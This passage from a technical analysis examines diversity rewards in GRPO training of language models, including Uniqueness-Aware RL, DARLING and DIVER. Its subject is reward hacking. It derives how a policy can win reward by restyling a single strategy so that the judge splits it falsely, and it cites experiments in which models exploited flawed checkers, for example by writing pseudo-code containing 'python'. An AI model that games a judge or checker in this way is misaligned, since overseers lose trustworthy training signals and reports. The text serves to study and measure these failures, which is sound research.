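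Suppose six of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, five using strategy A and one using strategy B, and the judge puts each of the two wrong rollouts in its own cluster. GRPO gives every correct rollout an advantage of 0.577 and every wrong one −1.73. Uniqueness-Aware RL, at full strength (α = 1), divides each advantage by cluster size. Each A rollout then gets 0.115 and the B rollout keeps 0.577, so the two strategies receive equal totals.

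Suppose the judge separates one A rollout from the other four because of its unusual notation. Its advantage rises from 0.115 to 0.577, which is five times the correct value and the same as the B rollout gets for using a different strategy. The other four rise slightly, to 0.144 each, because their cluster has shrunk. Strategy A's total advantage is now twice strategy B's. If the judge instead merges B into A's cluster, B's advantage falls from 0.577 to 0.096.

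Other reward rules respond less sharply. Hu and colleagues allow a square-root weight (α = 0.5), and Lee and colleagues also tried a smoothed version, √((1 + a)/(n + a)), with a = 2. The table gives the weight of a correct rollout under each rule, where a rollout with a strategy of its own has a weight of 1:

| Rule | A rollout, correct verdicts | A rollout, split off | Gain | B rollout, merged into A |
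|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.20 | 1 | 5.0 times | 0.17 |
| 1/√n | 0.45 | 1 | 2.2 times | 0.41 |
| √(3/(n + 2)) | 0.65 | 1 | 1.5 times | 0.61 |
| DARLING's pairwise score | 0.43 | 1 | 2.3 times | 0.29 |

With eight rollouts, one misjudged pair changes the pairwise score by only 1/7, from 3/7 to 4/7 for an A rollout. The table's last row shows a worse case, in which the notation makes the rollout look different from all four of the other A rollouts. Averaging over pairs limits the effect of isolated errors, but it helps little when one feature of a solution causes several wrong verdicts.

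A small diversity bonus can reward a false split as strongly as a large one. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct and use the same strategy, but the judge wrongly labels one as different. Each rollout earns 1 for correctness plus a bonus of β/n, where n is the number of rollouts the judge assigns to its strategy. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so β cancels out. The isolated rollout gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each, whether β is 1 or 0.01. Without the division, the isolated rollout's advantage would be 0.75β.

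Li and colleagues leave this division out of DARLING. In their test on open-ended prompts, removing it raised the number of distinct answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave on NoveltyBench from 3.35 to 5.49.

### Random and systematic errors

GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to the whole text, so the reward from a false split reinforces the rollout's strategy, notation and layout together. The effects on notation tend to average out if false splits fall on rollouts with different notations, but they add up if the same notation repeatedly causes the split.

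*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in programs that check answers. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is truly right, and systematic if it depends on the question and on what the model wrote. For a strategy judge, the true partition replaces the true answer.

Suppose the judge has a 10% chance of isolating each correct solution, whatever its style. Under the 1/n rule, the average weight of an A rollout rises from 0.20 to about 0.28 (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1), while B's weight stays at 1. The incentive to use B shrinks from 0.80 to 0.72, and individual rewards become noisier. But every way of writing an A solution gains the same 0.08, so the false splits don't favor any of them.

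*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO training with random errors in judging correctness. In this model, the errors multiply the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers by Youden's J, the same factor that shrinks differences in the pair share. As long as J is positive, the policy ends up as accurate as it would with a perfect checker, but takes longer. Real training runs have limited time and extra constraints, so random errors can still reduce final accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered it by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points.

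Systematic errors can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One faulty checker accepted wrong answers at random, and others accepted any output that contained a particular word. The table gives the share of new questions that each model answered correctly after training:

| What the checker wrongly accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
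|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Any output with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any output with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had different effects because each led the models to write in a different way. With "Certainly", the models put the word before mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving once wrong answers received as much reward as right ones. With "python", they wrote text that looked like code and then gave an arbitrary number as its output.

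Features that mislead a strategy judge are probably closer to "Certainly", because unusual notation or an extra heading doesn't necessarily make the mathematics wrong. Accuracy could therefore hold steady or even improve while the policy's real variety shrinks, and an evaluator who watched only accuracy and the judge's count would not notice the loss of variety.

### How the reward comes to favor a style

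A short derivation shows how training turns a predictable error into a habit. Consider a policy that always uses strategy A but has two ways of presenting it. With probability π it varies the presentation, choosing a new notation, set of headings or final check each time. Otherwise it uses a standard write-up. Both versions are correct with probability c. The judge isolates a correct solution with probability q₁ if its presentation is varied and q₀ if it is standard, and otherwise puts it in a cluster of size n. With a reward of 1/(cluster size) for correct solutions and nothing for wrong ones, the expected rewards are:

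varied: c × [q₁ + (1 − q₁)/n]

standard: c × [q₀ + (1 − q₀)/n]

difference: c × (1 − 1/n) × (q₁ − q₀)

Suppose a single adjustable number z controls the choice, with π = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of π with respect to z is π(1 − π), so the slope of the expected reward, R, is:

dR/dz = π(1 − π) × c × (1 − 1/n) × (q₁ − q₀)

Training moves z in the direction that raises R. If the judge isolates varied solutions more often than standard ones (q₁ > q₀), the slope is positive and varied presentation spreads. For example, with c = 0.8, n = 5, q₁ = 0.4 and q₀ = 0.02, a varied solution earns 0.42 on average and a standard one 0.17. If the judge isolates both kinds equally often (q₁ = q₀), the slope is zero and errors don't affect the style.

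Rad and colleagues derive an expression of the same form for right and wrong answers. They compare it to natural selection, because a type of answer becomes more common when its average advantage exceeds that of the whole population. The policy only has to produce both styles occasionally, so that training can compare their rewards. It doesn't need to intend to mislead the judge, or even to have any representation of the judge.

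The factor π(1 − π) is close to zero when a style is rare, so it spreads slowly at first, and a style that the policy never produces can't spread at all. For example, when Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" test with a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word during training, so the flaw had no effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Wang and colleagues, who planted eight biases in judges that scored answers against written criteria. The policies learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

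The derivation holds n and the judge's error rates fixed, so it gives the direction of a small step but can't predict where training will end. Gupta and Joshi identify the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO as the largest gap in the field, because the existing analysis covers only random errors.

#### Why one unusual style is not enough

A keyword that fools an answer checker earns reward in every output, but a style that fools a strategy judge gives an advantage only while it is uncommon. Suppose eight correct solutions all use strategy A, and the judge treats solutions in a certain notation as a separate strategy. If one solution uses that notation, it earns 1 under the 1/n rule, and the other seven earn 1/7 each. If four use it, all eight earn 1/4 each. If seven use it, they earn 1/7 each, and the one solution in standard notation earns 1.

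The advantage disappears when half the solutions use the notation. The group then earns a total of 2, where a perfect judge would give 1. The policy can earn more only by adding more styles. With eight styles that the judge counts as different strategies, the total reaches 8, the same as for eight real strategies. The reward therefore encourages a policy to present one strategy in as many styles as the judge will count separately.

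#### What happens when wrong attempts count

Uniqueness-Aware RL also applies its weights to penalties, which can remove the gain from false splits. Suppose all eight rollouts use strategy A, six are correct, and the judge puts all eight in one cluster. If the judge instead isolates one rollout, its advantage rises from 0.07 to 0.58 if it is correct and falls from −0.22 to −1.73 if it is wrong. When a style that causes false splits is equally common in correct and wrong rollouts, the average effect of isolating a rollout is (6 × 0.577 − 2 × 1.732)/8 = 0, so the style brings no gain.

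This balance fails in the opening example, where the two wrong attempts were already in separate clusters, so a false split could increase rewards but not penalties. It also fails if the style is more common in correct solutions. A final check might be one such style, because a model can complete it neatly only when the answer fits.

Egashira and colleagues have evidence that this kind of association matters. They measured the "conditional advantage" of a phrase, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it. It is positive when outputs with the phrase are more often correct than the others for the same question. They then trained about 60 models, each with a checker that accepted any output containing one particular phrase of three tokens (words or parts of words).

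The phrases "Add the first" and "Let me verify" each appeared in 5% to 6% of outputs before training. "Add the first" had a positive conditional advantage, and the model trained with it stalled at a true reward of 0.72. "Let me verify" had a negative conditional advantage and became less common during training, and that model reached 0.89, about as high as with a clean checker. A rare feature can therefore spread if it tends to accompany correct work, because the ordinary reward for correctness initially reinforces it.

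### When cosmetic variation pays better than a new strategy

A policy can earn the diversity reward as intended, by solving the problem with a different strategy, or it can earn it through a false split. Which earns more reward depends on how hard the different strategy is.

Take the opening group again, with a reward of 1/(cluster size) for correct solutions. The usual strategy succeeds 80% of the time and belongs to a cluster of five, so a standard attempt earns 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.16 on average. If varied presentation causes a false split with probability q, the average becomes:

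0.8 × [q + (1 − q)/5] = 0.16 + 0.64q

Suppose a truly different strategy succeeds 50% of the time. The judge recognizes it 90% of the time and otherwise merges it into the cluster of five, where it earns 1/6:

0.5 × [0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/6] ≈ 0.458

The two are equal when q is about 0.47. Above that, rewriting the usual solution pays better than learning the new strategy. If the new strategy succeeds only 30% of the time, it earns 0.275, and the break-even point falls to about 0.18:

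| Success rate of the new strategy | Its average reward | Split probability above which rewriting pays better |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.733 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.458 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.275 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.183 | 0.04 |

When an alternative strategy is harder to carry out, a smaller flaw in the judge can draw training away from it. But a policy needs the most help with strategies it can't yet carry out reliably. If the new strategy succeeds less than about 17% of the time, it earns less than the usual one even if the judge never makes a false split.

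Giving rarity less weight doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the reward for a real alternative as well as for a false split. Under the 1/√n rule, the usual strategy earns 0.36 without any false splits and a new strategy with 50% success earns 0.47, so the break-even probability falls from 0.47 to 0.25. With 30% success, the new strategy earns 0.28, which is less than the usual one earns even without false splits.

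Rewriting may also have drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Strange notation could cause mistakes, or a long extra check could push the response past the length limit. If varied presentation lowered the usual strategy's success rate from 80% to 70%, the break-even probability for the alternative with 50% success would rise from 0.47 to about 0.57. But many cosmetic changes, such as new headings or a method name at the top, have almost no drawbacks.

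The reliability of a flaw mattered in Egashira and colleagues' experiments too. When the checker always accepted outputs containing "python", accuracy collapsed. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training slowed considerably, but accuracy did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word and trained almost as well as with a checker without the flaw. A model that can learn to answer more than 85% of questions correctly has little to gain from a trick that works half the time. This explains the end of training better than the beginning, when the models answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly.

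### What false merges withhold

False merges make cosmetic rewriting more attractive only by comparison, because they reduce the reward for using a real alternative. In the break-even example, raising the merge probability from 10% to 50% reduces the new strategy's average reward from 0.458 to 0.292. Rewriting then earns more reward than the new strategy if its probability of causing a false split is above 0.21, down from 0.47.

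If the judge merges the new strategy more than about 82% of the time, the strategy earns less than the usual one even without false splits. For a strategy that succeeds only 30% of the time, the limit is 56%. Above these limits, training would make the new strategy rarer, even though the reward was meant to preserve it.

Random merges only dilute the reward, but a judge may merge a particular strategy with another every time. A judge that always groups completing the square with the quadratic formula would never reward completing the square as a different strategy. Egashira and colleagues point to a similar case for answer checkers. If a checker rejects every answer to questions in some field, training on that field can't improve the policy, because all its answers there earn the same reward.

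The most common correct solution tends to crowd out the others, as it does in Rad and colleagues' model, and a strategy the judge doesn't recognize also has no protection from this. As the strategy becomes rarer, the judge gets fewer chances to recognize it. If the policy uses it in 5% of rollouts, about 34% of eight-rollout groups contain it. At 1%, about 8% do.

Similar errors in correctness rewards moderately reduce measured performance. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which the usual checker wrongly rejected some correct answers. Correcting those verdicts raised the trained model's score from 51.8 to 54.5. False merges are only loosely comparable, because a merged solution still receives part of its reward.

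A policy can sometimes learn to avoid a checker's errors by changing how it presents its answers. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept answering in English but inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. Both models then improved at arithmetic after a delay.

A policy with a real alternative might similarly learn to name its method in the first line, which would help the judge recognize the alternative. This is harmless and may even help readers. But if the judge relies on these names, the policy can also put a new method's name on the usual solution, so naming methods could raise s even as it lowers m.

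### Why the false split rate rises during training

Researchers normally measure s on solutions from policies that have never trained against the judge, so the result is an average over the styles those policies use. Training against the judge makes the styles that cause false splits more common, which raises the average even if the judge's response to each style stays the same.

Suppose the judge isolates 2% of standard solutions and 40% of varied ones, as in the derivation. If 5% of solutions are varied before training, the judge isolates 3.9% of all solutions. If these errors are independent, s, the share of same-strategy pairs that the judge separates, is about 8%. If training raises the share of varied solutions to 60%, the judge isolates 24.8% of all solutions and s rises to about 43%.

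A test before training could easily miss the problem. If varied solutions make up 5% of the policy's output, a random sample of 40 solutions has a 13% chance of containing none. If they make up 1%, the chance is 67%. Even a larger test would only measure how often the weakness appears, but the danger depends on how much reward the policy would gain by making it appear more often.

Egashira and colleagues observed this kind of drift in a checker that accepted answers close to the right one. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. In another comparison, they halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors in only one direction. The narrower checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, particularly for OLMo, so the initial error rate didn't predict which checker would work better.

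Language models that act as judges show related problems. Gupta and Joshi report three examples:

- Zhou and colleagues tested judges that had no reference answer. As the models that wrote the solutions became stronger, the share of wrong solutions that the judges correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17%. This was a comparison between models, without any training against the judges.
- Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with a weak judge that checked answers against written criteria. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited as training went on, the share it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.
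- Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against a model that scores individual reasoning steps. When they rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain came from wording.

None of these studies measured false splits between strategies, but they make it plausible that s would rise. Lee and colleagues concluded that a policy they rewarded for strategy diversity had learned its judge's preferences. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured whether checkers with a reference answer become less accurate as a policy trains against them, so they treat this as a hypothesis.

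The break-even point can also move during training. The policy trains most on its usual strategy, so that strategy is likely to improve fastest. If its success rate rises from 80% to 95% while the alternative stays at 50%, the split probability above which rewriting earns more reward than the alternative falls from 0.47 to 0.35. A flaw too small to be worth exploiting at the start can therefore become worth exploiting later, even if the judge doesn't change.

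The false merge rate m may instead fall, even though the judge has not improved. Suppose a policy mostly uses strategy A but occasionally uses B or C, equally often. The judge always distinguishes B from A but never distinguishes C from A, so it merges half of the pairs that combine A with one of the rarer strategies. If the policy then stops using C because C earns no diversity reward, the judge makes no more mistakes on such pairs, and the measured m falls.

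## What happened when strategy diversity was rewarded in training?

Rewarding variety raised pass@k in several training experiments. But when Lee and colleagues compared the judge that set the reward with a judge outside the training loop, the outside judge counted fewer strategies after training with the diversity reward than after ordinary training. Both results can be true because pass@k and the number of strategies are different measures.

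### Rewards for surface differences

The diversity rewards that take the least compute need no judge, because a program can compare the texts directly. Li and colleagues tested one as an alternative to DARLING's classifier. It rewarded each response for the share of its 4-grams (sequences of four words) that appeared in no other response to the same problem. After this training, Qwen3-4B solved 22.5% of competition problems per attempt, compared with 23.4% after plain GRPO and 26.9% after DARLING.

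The policy often earned the 4-gram reward by switching to another language or commenting on the difficulty of the problem. One printed response gives its final answer to a geometry problem, then discusses the hard parts, similar problems and how difficult the problem was. This exploit is easy to spot by reading the response, because nothing after the final answer can be a new strategy. But average pass@128 rose slightly, from 53.4% with GRPO to 54.5%, so an evaluator who used it to measure variety would have seen a small improvement.

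DIVER uses surface rewards more cautiously. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward a solution either for sharing little text with the other attempts or for containing equations that the others lack. They give the bonus only to correct answers, cap it and reduce its weight during training. When they also gave it to wrong answers, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell. A length penalty stopped responses from growing, but accuracy remained poor.

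With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two versions of DIVER averaged 42.3% and 43.0% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO variant that encourages exploration. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2 rank solutions by completeness, consistency, relevance and efficiency. DIVER's solutions ranked first in 76.4% of cases, which the researchers took as evidence that the gains went beyond surface variation. But ranking solutions by quality doesn't measure how many strategies a policy uses.

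Lee and colleagues counted the strategies. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with both versions of DIVER and with DQO, which rewards a group of solutions for having widely spread embeddings. The table gives cov@16, the expected number of strategies among 16 correct solutions:

| Training | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Three repeated runs, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.302 | 2.129 | – |
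| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.791 | 1.707 ± 0.091 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.766 | 1.690 ± 0.141 |
| DIVER, text | 1.519 | 1.756 | 1.613 ± 0.088 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.712 | 1.753 ± 0.124 |

Every trained policy used fewer strategies than the base model, according to both judges, and the decline appeared again in the repeated runs. None of the diversity rewards clearly beat plain GRPO.

The diversity rewards did not increase the number of strategies in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, either. GPT-5.2 counted 1.761 strategies after training with GRPO and between 1.508 and 1.573 after training with the three diversity rewards, though each result came from a single run.

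Pairs of solutions that used the same approach accounted for 80.6% of the rise in DIVER's textual diversity. Similarly, in the equation version, solutions with the same approach came to share fewer equations, while equation diversity in groups that mixed two approaches stayed fairly constant.

### A judge inside the training loop

Hu, Zhang and colleagues had suggested language-model judges as a possible improvement on their surface measures. Lee and colleagues tried this by putting a judge's clusters into DIVER's reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for 100 steps on MATH, with eight rollouts per problem. The in-loop judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, grouped the correct rollouts by strategy, and each rollout earned a smaller bonus the larger its group was. GPT-5.2 was the held-out judge and had no part in the training.

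They tried the three formulas described earlier: 1/√n, its smoothed version and 1/n. They then used each judge to compute cov@16 on 150 problems. Accuracy comes from OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The last column is a subtraction added here:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | cov@16, GPT-5.2 (held-out) | cov@16, Qwen (in-loop) | GPT-5.2 minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
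| None (base model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.302 | 2.031 | +0.271 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.786 | 1.702 | +0.084 |
| 1/√n | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.426 | 1.657 | −0.231 |
| 1/√n, smoothed | 29.4% | 64.3% | 1.499 | 1.786 | −0.287 |
| 1/n | 29.5% | 66.2% | 1.492 | 1.708 | −0.216 |

According to GPT-5.2, all three judge rewards left the policy with fewer strategies than plain GRPO did. With the 1/√n reward, cov@16 fell 38% from the base model's level, compared with 22% after GRPO. According to Qwen, it fell 18% with the 1/√n reward and 16% after GRPO. Changing the amount of smoothing did not affect how well the reward preserved variety.

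These percentages understate the loss, because cov@16 can't fall below 1. The 1/√n policy lost 67% of its strategies beyond the first by GPT-5.2's count (from 1.302 to 0.426) and 36% by Qwen's (from 1.031 to 0.657).

The 150 problems were fairly easy for the policy. Lee and colleagues kept a problem only if every version of the 3B model, including the untrained one, produced at least 16 correct solutions, so the results don't show what the reward did on problems the base model rarely solved. The problems also came from MATH's training set, and the paper does not state whether the policies had trained on them.

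### Did the policy exploit its judge?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to raise Qwen's counts instead of using a wider range of strategies. Their main evidence is that GPT-5.2 counted more strategies than Qwen for the two policies that had never trained with Qwen as the judge, but fewer for all three that had. If Qwen simply drew coarser distinctions than GPT-5.2, it should have counted fewer strategies for every policy.

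Part of the shift also happened without a judge in the reward, since GRPO alone narrowed the gap between the judges from 0.271 to 0.084. The judge rewards moved the gap 0.30 to 0.37 further than GRPO did, and only this difference can be evidence of exploitation.

The order of GPT-5.2's and Claude's strategy counts also reversed after training with DIVER's text reward, which used neither model. The gap between their counts changed by 0.41, nearly as much as the 0.50 change between GPT-5.2 and Qwen in the 1/√n run. A change in how the policy writes, or in which strategies it favors, may be enough to reverse which of two judges counts more strategies.

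Qwen's count for the DIVER text policy would therefore be a useful control. If it were also higher than GPT-5.2's, the reversal would be weak evidence of exploitation. Lee and colleagues report neither that count nor Claude's counts for the judge-reward policies, so the case against those policies depends on GPT-5.2's counts alone.

#### The in-loop score barely moved

A policy that exploits a judge should score better with that judge than a policy trained without the reward. Qwen's cov@16 for the three judge-reward policies ranged from 0.045 below GRPO's to 0.084 above it. GRPO's score had a standard deviation of 0.091 across repeated runs, so these differences could be noise.

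The policy could still have exploited Qwen's errors if an increase in false splits offset a decrease in the number of strategies it used. GPT-5.2's counts suggest that the 1/√n policy used 0.36 fewer strategies than the GRPO policy. Qwen's count would hardly change if false splits added about 0.32 to it. But the same counts could arise if the reward had little effect on the policy's behavior toward Qwen and the two judges drew the boundaries between strategies differently for these solutions.

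The diversity reward during training would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it, although it does give cov@16 at successive checkpoints. The reward depended on at most eight correct rollouts at a time, while cov@16 depends on up to 64 solutions clustered in two rounds, so a policy could learn to look varied in small groups without raising its cov@16.

In the 1/√n run, the judges' order flipped within the first few steps. As shown earlier, a style spreads slowly when it is rare, so the early flip suggests a style that was already common in the base model's solutions. The flip could also reflect changes that any reinforcement learning would have caused.

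#### Faster learning and luck

Some of the lost variety may have come from faster learning. The judge-reward policies were more accurate per attempt than the GRPO policy, and variety tends to fall as accuracy rises during training. When Lee and colleagues trained with GRPO for 200 steps instead of 100, pass@1 rose to 31.4% and cov@16 fell to 1.450, about where the judge-reward policies were after 100 steps.

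Linear interpolation between GRPO's two results gives a cov@16 of about 1.61 to 1.63 at the accuracy of the judge-reward policies. The difference in accuracy would therefore explain about half of their shortfall relative to GRPO. This estimate is rough because each result comes from a single run.

Lee and colleagues repeated GRPO and the surface rewards with three random seeds, but not the judge rewards. The three judge-reward results are 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations below the average of the repeated GRPO runs. Luck probably does not explain all three, although a standard deviation estimated from three runs is uncertain. The results are only 1.3 to 2.1 standard deviations below the repeated runs of DIVER's text reward. The evidence that the judge reward failed to preserve variety is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced variety more than a reward for wording did.

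#### No examples of the exploit

Qwen might have separated solutions because of notation or headings, or because of real differences that GPT-5.2 grouped together. The gap between the judges fits either explanation, and we can't check which is right because the paper includes no solutions from the judge-reward policies and nobody labeled the pairs on which the judges disagreed. GPT-5.2's agreement with people, discussed earlier, was measured on other models' solutions, so it may not hold here.

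Reading the solutions might not settle the question quickly. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits language models that judge answers to grade-school math problems. The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, without the obvious filler that the 4-gram reward produced. A policy that exploits a strategy judge could likewise write normal-looking solutions that differ only in their setup or the theorem they name.

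Exploitation remains a plausible explanation for the part of the shift that exceeds GRPO's, and the reward formula clearly creates an incentive for it. But the experiment covers one policy size and one in-loop judge, and Lee and colleagues call for tests with larger models before anyone generalizes from it.

### Why other studies report success

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the 1/n reward raised pass@32 from 64.4% to 66.2%, but the strategy count from GPT-5.2 fell from 1.786 to 1.492. The base model had the most strategies and the lowest pass@32. Even a policy with one reliable strategy can score well on pass@k, so Lee and colleagues could have reported a modest success if they had measured only accuracy.

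The more favorable studies rely mainly on pass@k:

| Method | What set the diversity reward | Pass@k compared with GRPO | Independent count of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness-Aware RL | A larger language model that clusters the whole group | Higher, especially for k of 32 or more | By people, on 20 problems, compared with the untrained model |
| DARLING | A trained classifier that compares pairs | Pass@128 up 7.62 and 10.16 points | None in mathematics |
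| DIVER | Differences in text or equations | Higher on most benchmarks | By Lee and colleagues' judges, with no clear gain |
| DIVER with a judge reward | Qwen's clusters | Pass@32 between 0.1 points lower and 1.8 higher | By GPT-5.2, lower than GRPO |

Orney and colleagues also report pass@k gains of up to 20% for Poly-EPO, whose reward depends on a judge's clusters.

#### Uniqueness-Aware RL

Hu and colleagues summarize pass@k by the area under its curve, which is roughly the average pass@k over all values of k up to a limit. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, with a limit of 64, this average was 13.1% before training with either method. GRPO lowered it to 11.6%, while Uniqueness-Aware RL, which uses diversity weighting, raised it to 16.0%.

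The advantage was smaller in physics, where the figures were 23.6% after Uniqueness-Aware RL and 22.8% after GRPO. When the limit was 256, the trained model merely matched the untrained one on mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general benchmark. The published scores have no error bars.

Hu and colleagues also found that the policy's entropy, the randomness of its word choices, stayed higher with their method than with GRPO. This is weak evidence of more strategies because, as they argue when motivating the method, wording can vary while the strategy stays the same.

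In a human evaluation that measured strategies directly, they collected human solutions to 20 hard AIME problems, typically three to five per problem, and merged those with the same main idea. They sampled 32 attempts from each model and checked which of the human methods appeared among the correct attempts. The trained model covered more methods on four problems, and the two models tied on the other 16. On one geometry problem, the trained model used all five known methods, while the untrained model used two.

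The training judge had no role in this count, so a policy could not raise its score by triggering that judge's false splits. But if the two models were equally varied, and each of the four untied problems was equally likely to favor either one, all four would still favor the trained model with probability 1/16, or about 6%. The comparison was also with the untrained model, not with GRPO, so the gain can't be credited to the diversity weighting alone.

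The number of distinct methods found also depends on how many solutions are correct. Suppose a method accounts for 10% of a model's correct solutions. If four of the 32 attempts are correct, the method has a 34% chance of appearing among them. If training raises the number of correct attempts to 16 without changing the mix of methods, that chance rises to 81%. Because cov@16 always uses 16 correct solutions, it avoids this effect.

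#### DARLING

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters using either DARLING or GRPO, then compared them on four competition benchmarks. DARLING raised average pass@1 over GRPO by 3.51 points for the smaller model and 1.90 points for the larger one. It raised pass@128 by 7.62 and 10.16 points, respectively.

These averages give each benchmark equal weight, although OlympiadBench has 675 problems and the other three have 30 each. The 14B model's largest gain, from 34.4% to 50.4% on the HMMT competition, amounts to about five problems. Weighting every problem equally reduces the gains in pass@128 to about 4.6 and 5.7 points. But both models improved on all four benchmarks, so the result doesn't depend on a single small test.

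The diversity reward is a more likely cause of DARLING's improvement than its removal of GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When Li and colleagues tested that removal alone on the 4B model, average pass@128 hardly changed (53.42% with the division, 53.37% without). But they did not have people or another judge count strategies in mathematics, so the reward could have helped without increasing the number of strategies, for example by continuing to provide a training signal when every rollout is correct.

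The evidence on variety is stronger for open-ended prompts. On NoveltyBench, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers before training, 2.08 after GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. Separate classifiers counted the answers and set the reward, but both learned from the same collection of human labels. The printed examples also show real differences. When asked where to shop for a wallet, the original 70-billion-parameter model named Amazon four times, while the DARLING version named three different shops in four answers.

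### Can the results be reconciled?

The studies differ in several ways that could affect the outcome, including problem difficulty. Lee and colleagues counted strategies on problems the base model could already solve, while gains in pass@128 come from problems a model rarely solves. A diversity reward might help a policy find its first correct strategy on a hard problem and still reduce the number of strategies it uses on easier ones.

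The rewards also differ in ways described earlier. For example, DARLING averages over pairs, and Uniqueness-Aware RL uses weighted penalties and a larger judge. Any of these choices could reduce exploitation, but no experiment has changed them one at a time and counted strategies with a held-out judge.

Some later work does count strategies after training. *F-GRPO* (2026) modifies GRPO to protect rare correct solutions. With eight rollouts per problem, it reached a pass@256 of 70.3%, about the same as GRPO's 70.1% with 32 rollouts. GPT-5.1 also scored F-GRPO's solutions higher for strategy diversity than GRPO's on all four benchmarks it judged. This suggests that training can preserve more variety than GRPO does, but *F-GRPO* did not test a judge as a reward.

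*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) describes a more carefully controlled count for VEPO, another training method that encourages exploration. It compares VEPO with GRPO on 441 problems for which both policies had at least eight correct solutions, matching the number of correct solutions on each problem. A fixed program pools the two policies' solutions and clusters them by their embeddings, so the same cluster boundaries apply to both. Two mathematicians labeled 600 pairs of solutions, with an agreement of 0.82 (kappa), and on separate pairs the program had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. The studies of Uniqueness-Aware RL and DARLING have no comparable count against GRPO.

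In some fields, a program can check which strategy a solution uses. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) rewards a model for solving optimization problems with different strategies from a set of three. The model declares its strategy, and fixed rules check the declaration against the program it wrote, to stop it from earning reward by changing only the declaration. Written mathematical solutions rarely allow such a check.

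### Varied examples instead of a reward

Lee and colleagues also tried to teach variety without a diversity reward. They had Qwen3-14B write two responses to each of 2,000 problems. One response contained three solutions that used different approaches, and the other gave one approach in three formats: numbered steps, compact equations and detailed prose. They kept only the problems where all six solutions were correct, then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on the varied approaches and another on the varied formats.

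The format copy is a useful control for surface variety. When each copy wrote three solutions to each OlympiadBench problem, 67.6% of the approach copy's solutions were correct, compared with 55.5% of the format copy's. The approach copy got at least one of the three right on 69.8% of problems, and the format copy did so on 65.8%. On AIME, the approach copy did slightly worse on this second measure, with 56.7% against 58.3%. The two copies were almost equally accurate when asked for a single solution.

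The benefit depended on whether the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On problems that Qwen3-4B could solve by several approaches, the approach copy led by 11.7 percentage points. On 30 problems where it could not carry out the alternatives, the lead was 3.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Diversity rewards have a similar limit, as shown earlier.

This experiment avoids the risk that the model learns to exploit a judge during training, but it doesn't show how many strategies the approach copy used. Lee and colleagues counted phrases such as "another approach" and "another method", and the approach copy wrote them more often than the format copy did. But a model can write those phrases and then repeat the same strategy.

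## What judge error rates leave a count or reward trustworthy?

The tolerable error rate depends on whether the judge's verdicts are used to count strategies, rank policies or compute a reward. A count is wrong whenever false splits and false merges don't cancel. A ranking of two policies can still be right despite large errors if they affect both policies equally. A reward can fail because the judge misreads one way of writing, even if nearly all its other verdicts are right. The limits calculated here are illustrative arithmetic under stated assumptions, not published thresholds.

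### Reporting a count

Suppose the correct solutions to a problem divide equally between two strategies, and an evaluator accepts an average error of 10%, or 0.2 clusters. If the judge wrongly isolates each solution with probability e, and isolated solutions stay alone after clustering, a sample of n solutions contains e × n false singletons on average. The evaluator therefore needs

e ≤ 0.2 / n

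which is 2.5% for eight solutions and about 0.3% for 64.

For false merges, suppose instead that the judge errs independently on each pair and that transitive closure builds the clusters. A single false "same" verdict between the two strategies then joins them. With k solutions per strategy there are k² pairs on which this can happen, so keeping the chance of a wrong join below 10% requires

m ≤ 1 − 0.9^(1/k²)

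The table gives both limits, each calculated as if the other kind of error never occurred. It also converts e into s, the share of same-strategy pairs that the judge would separate:

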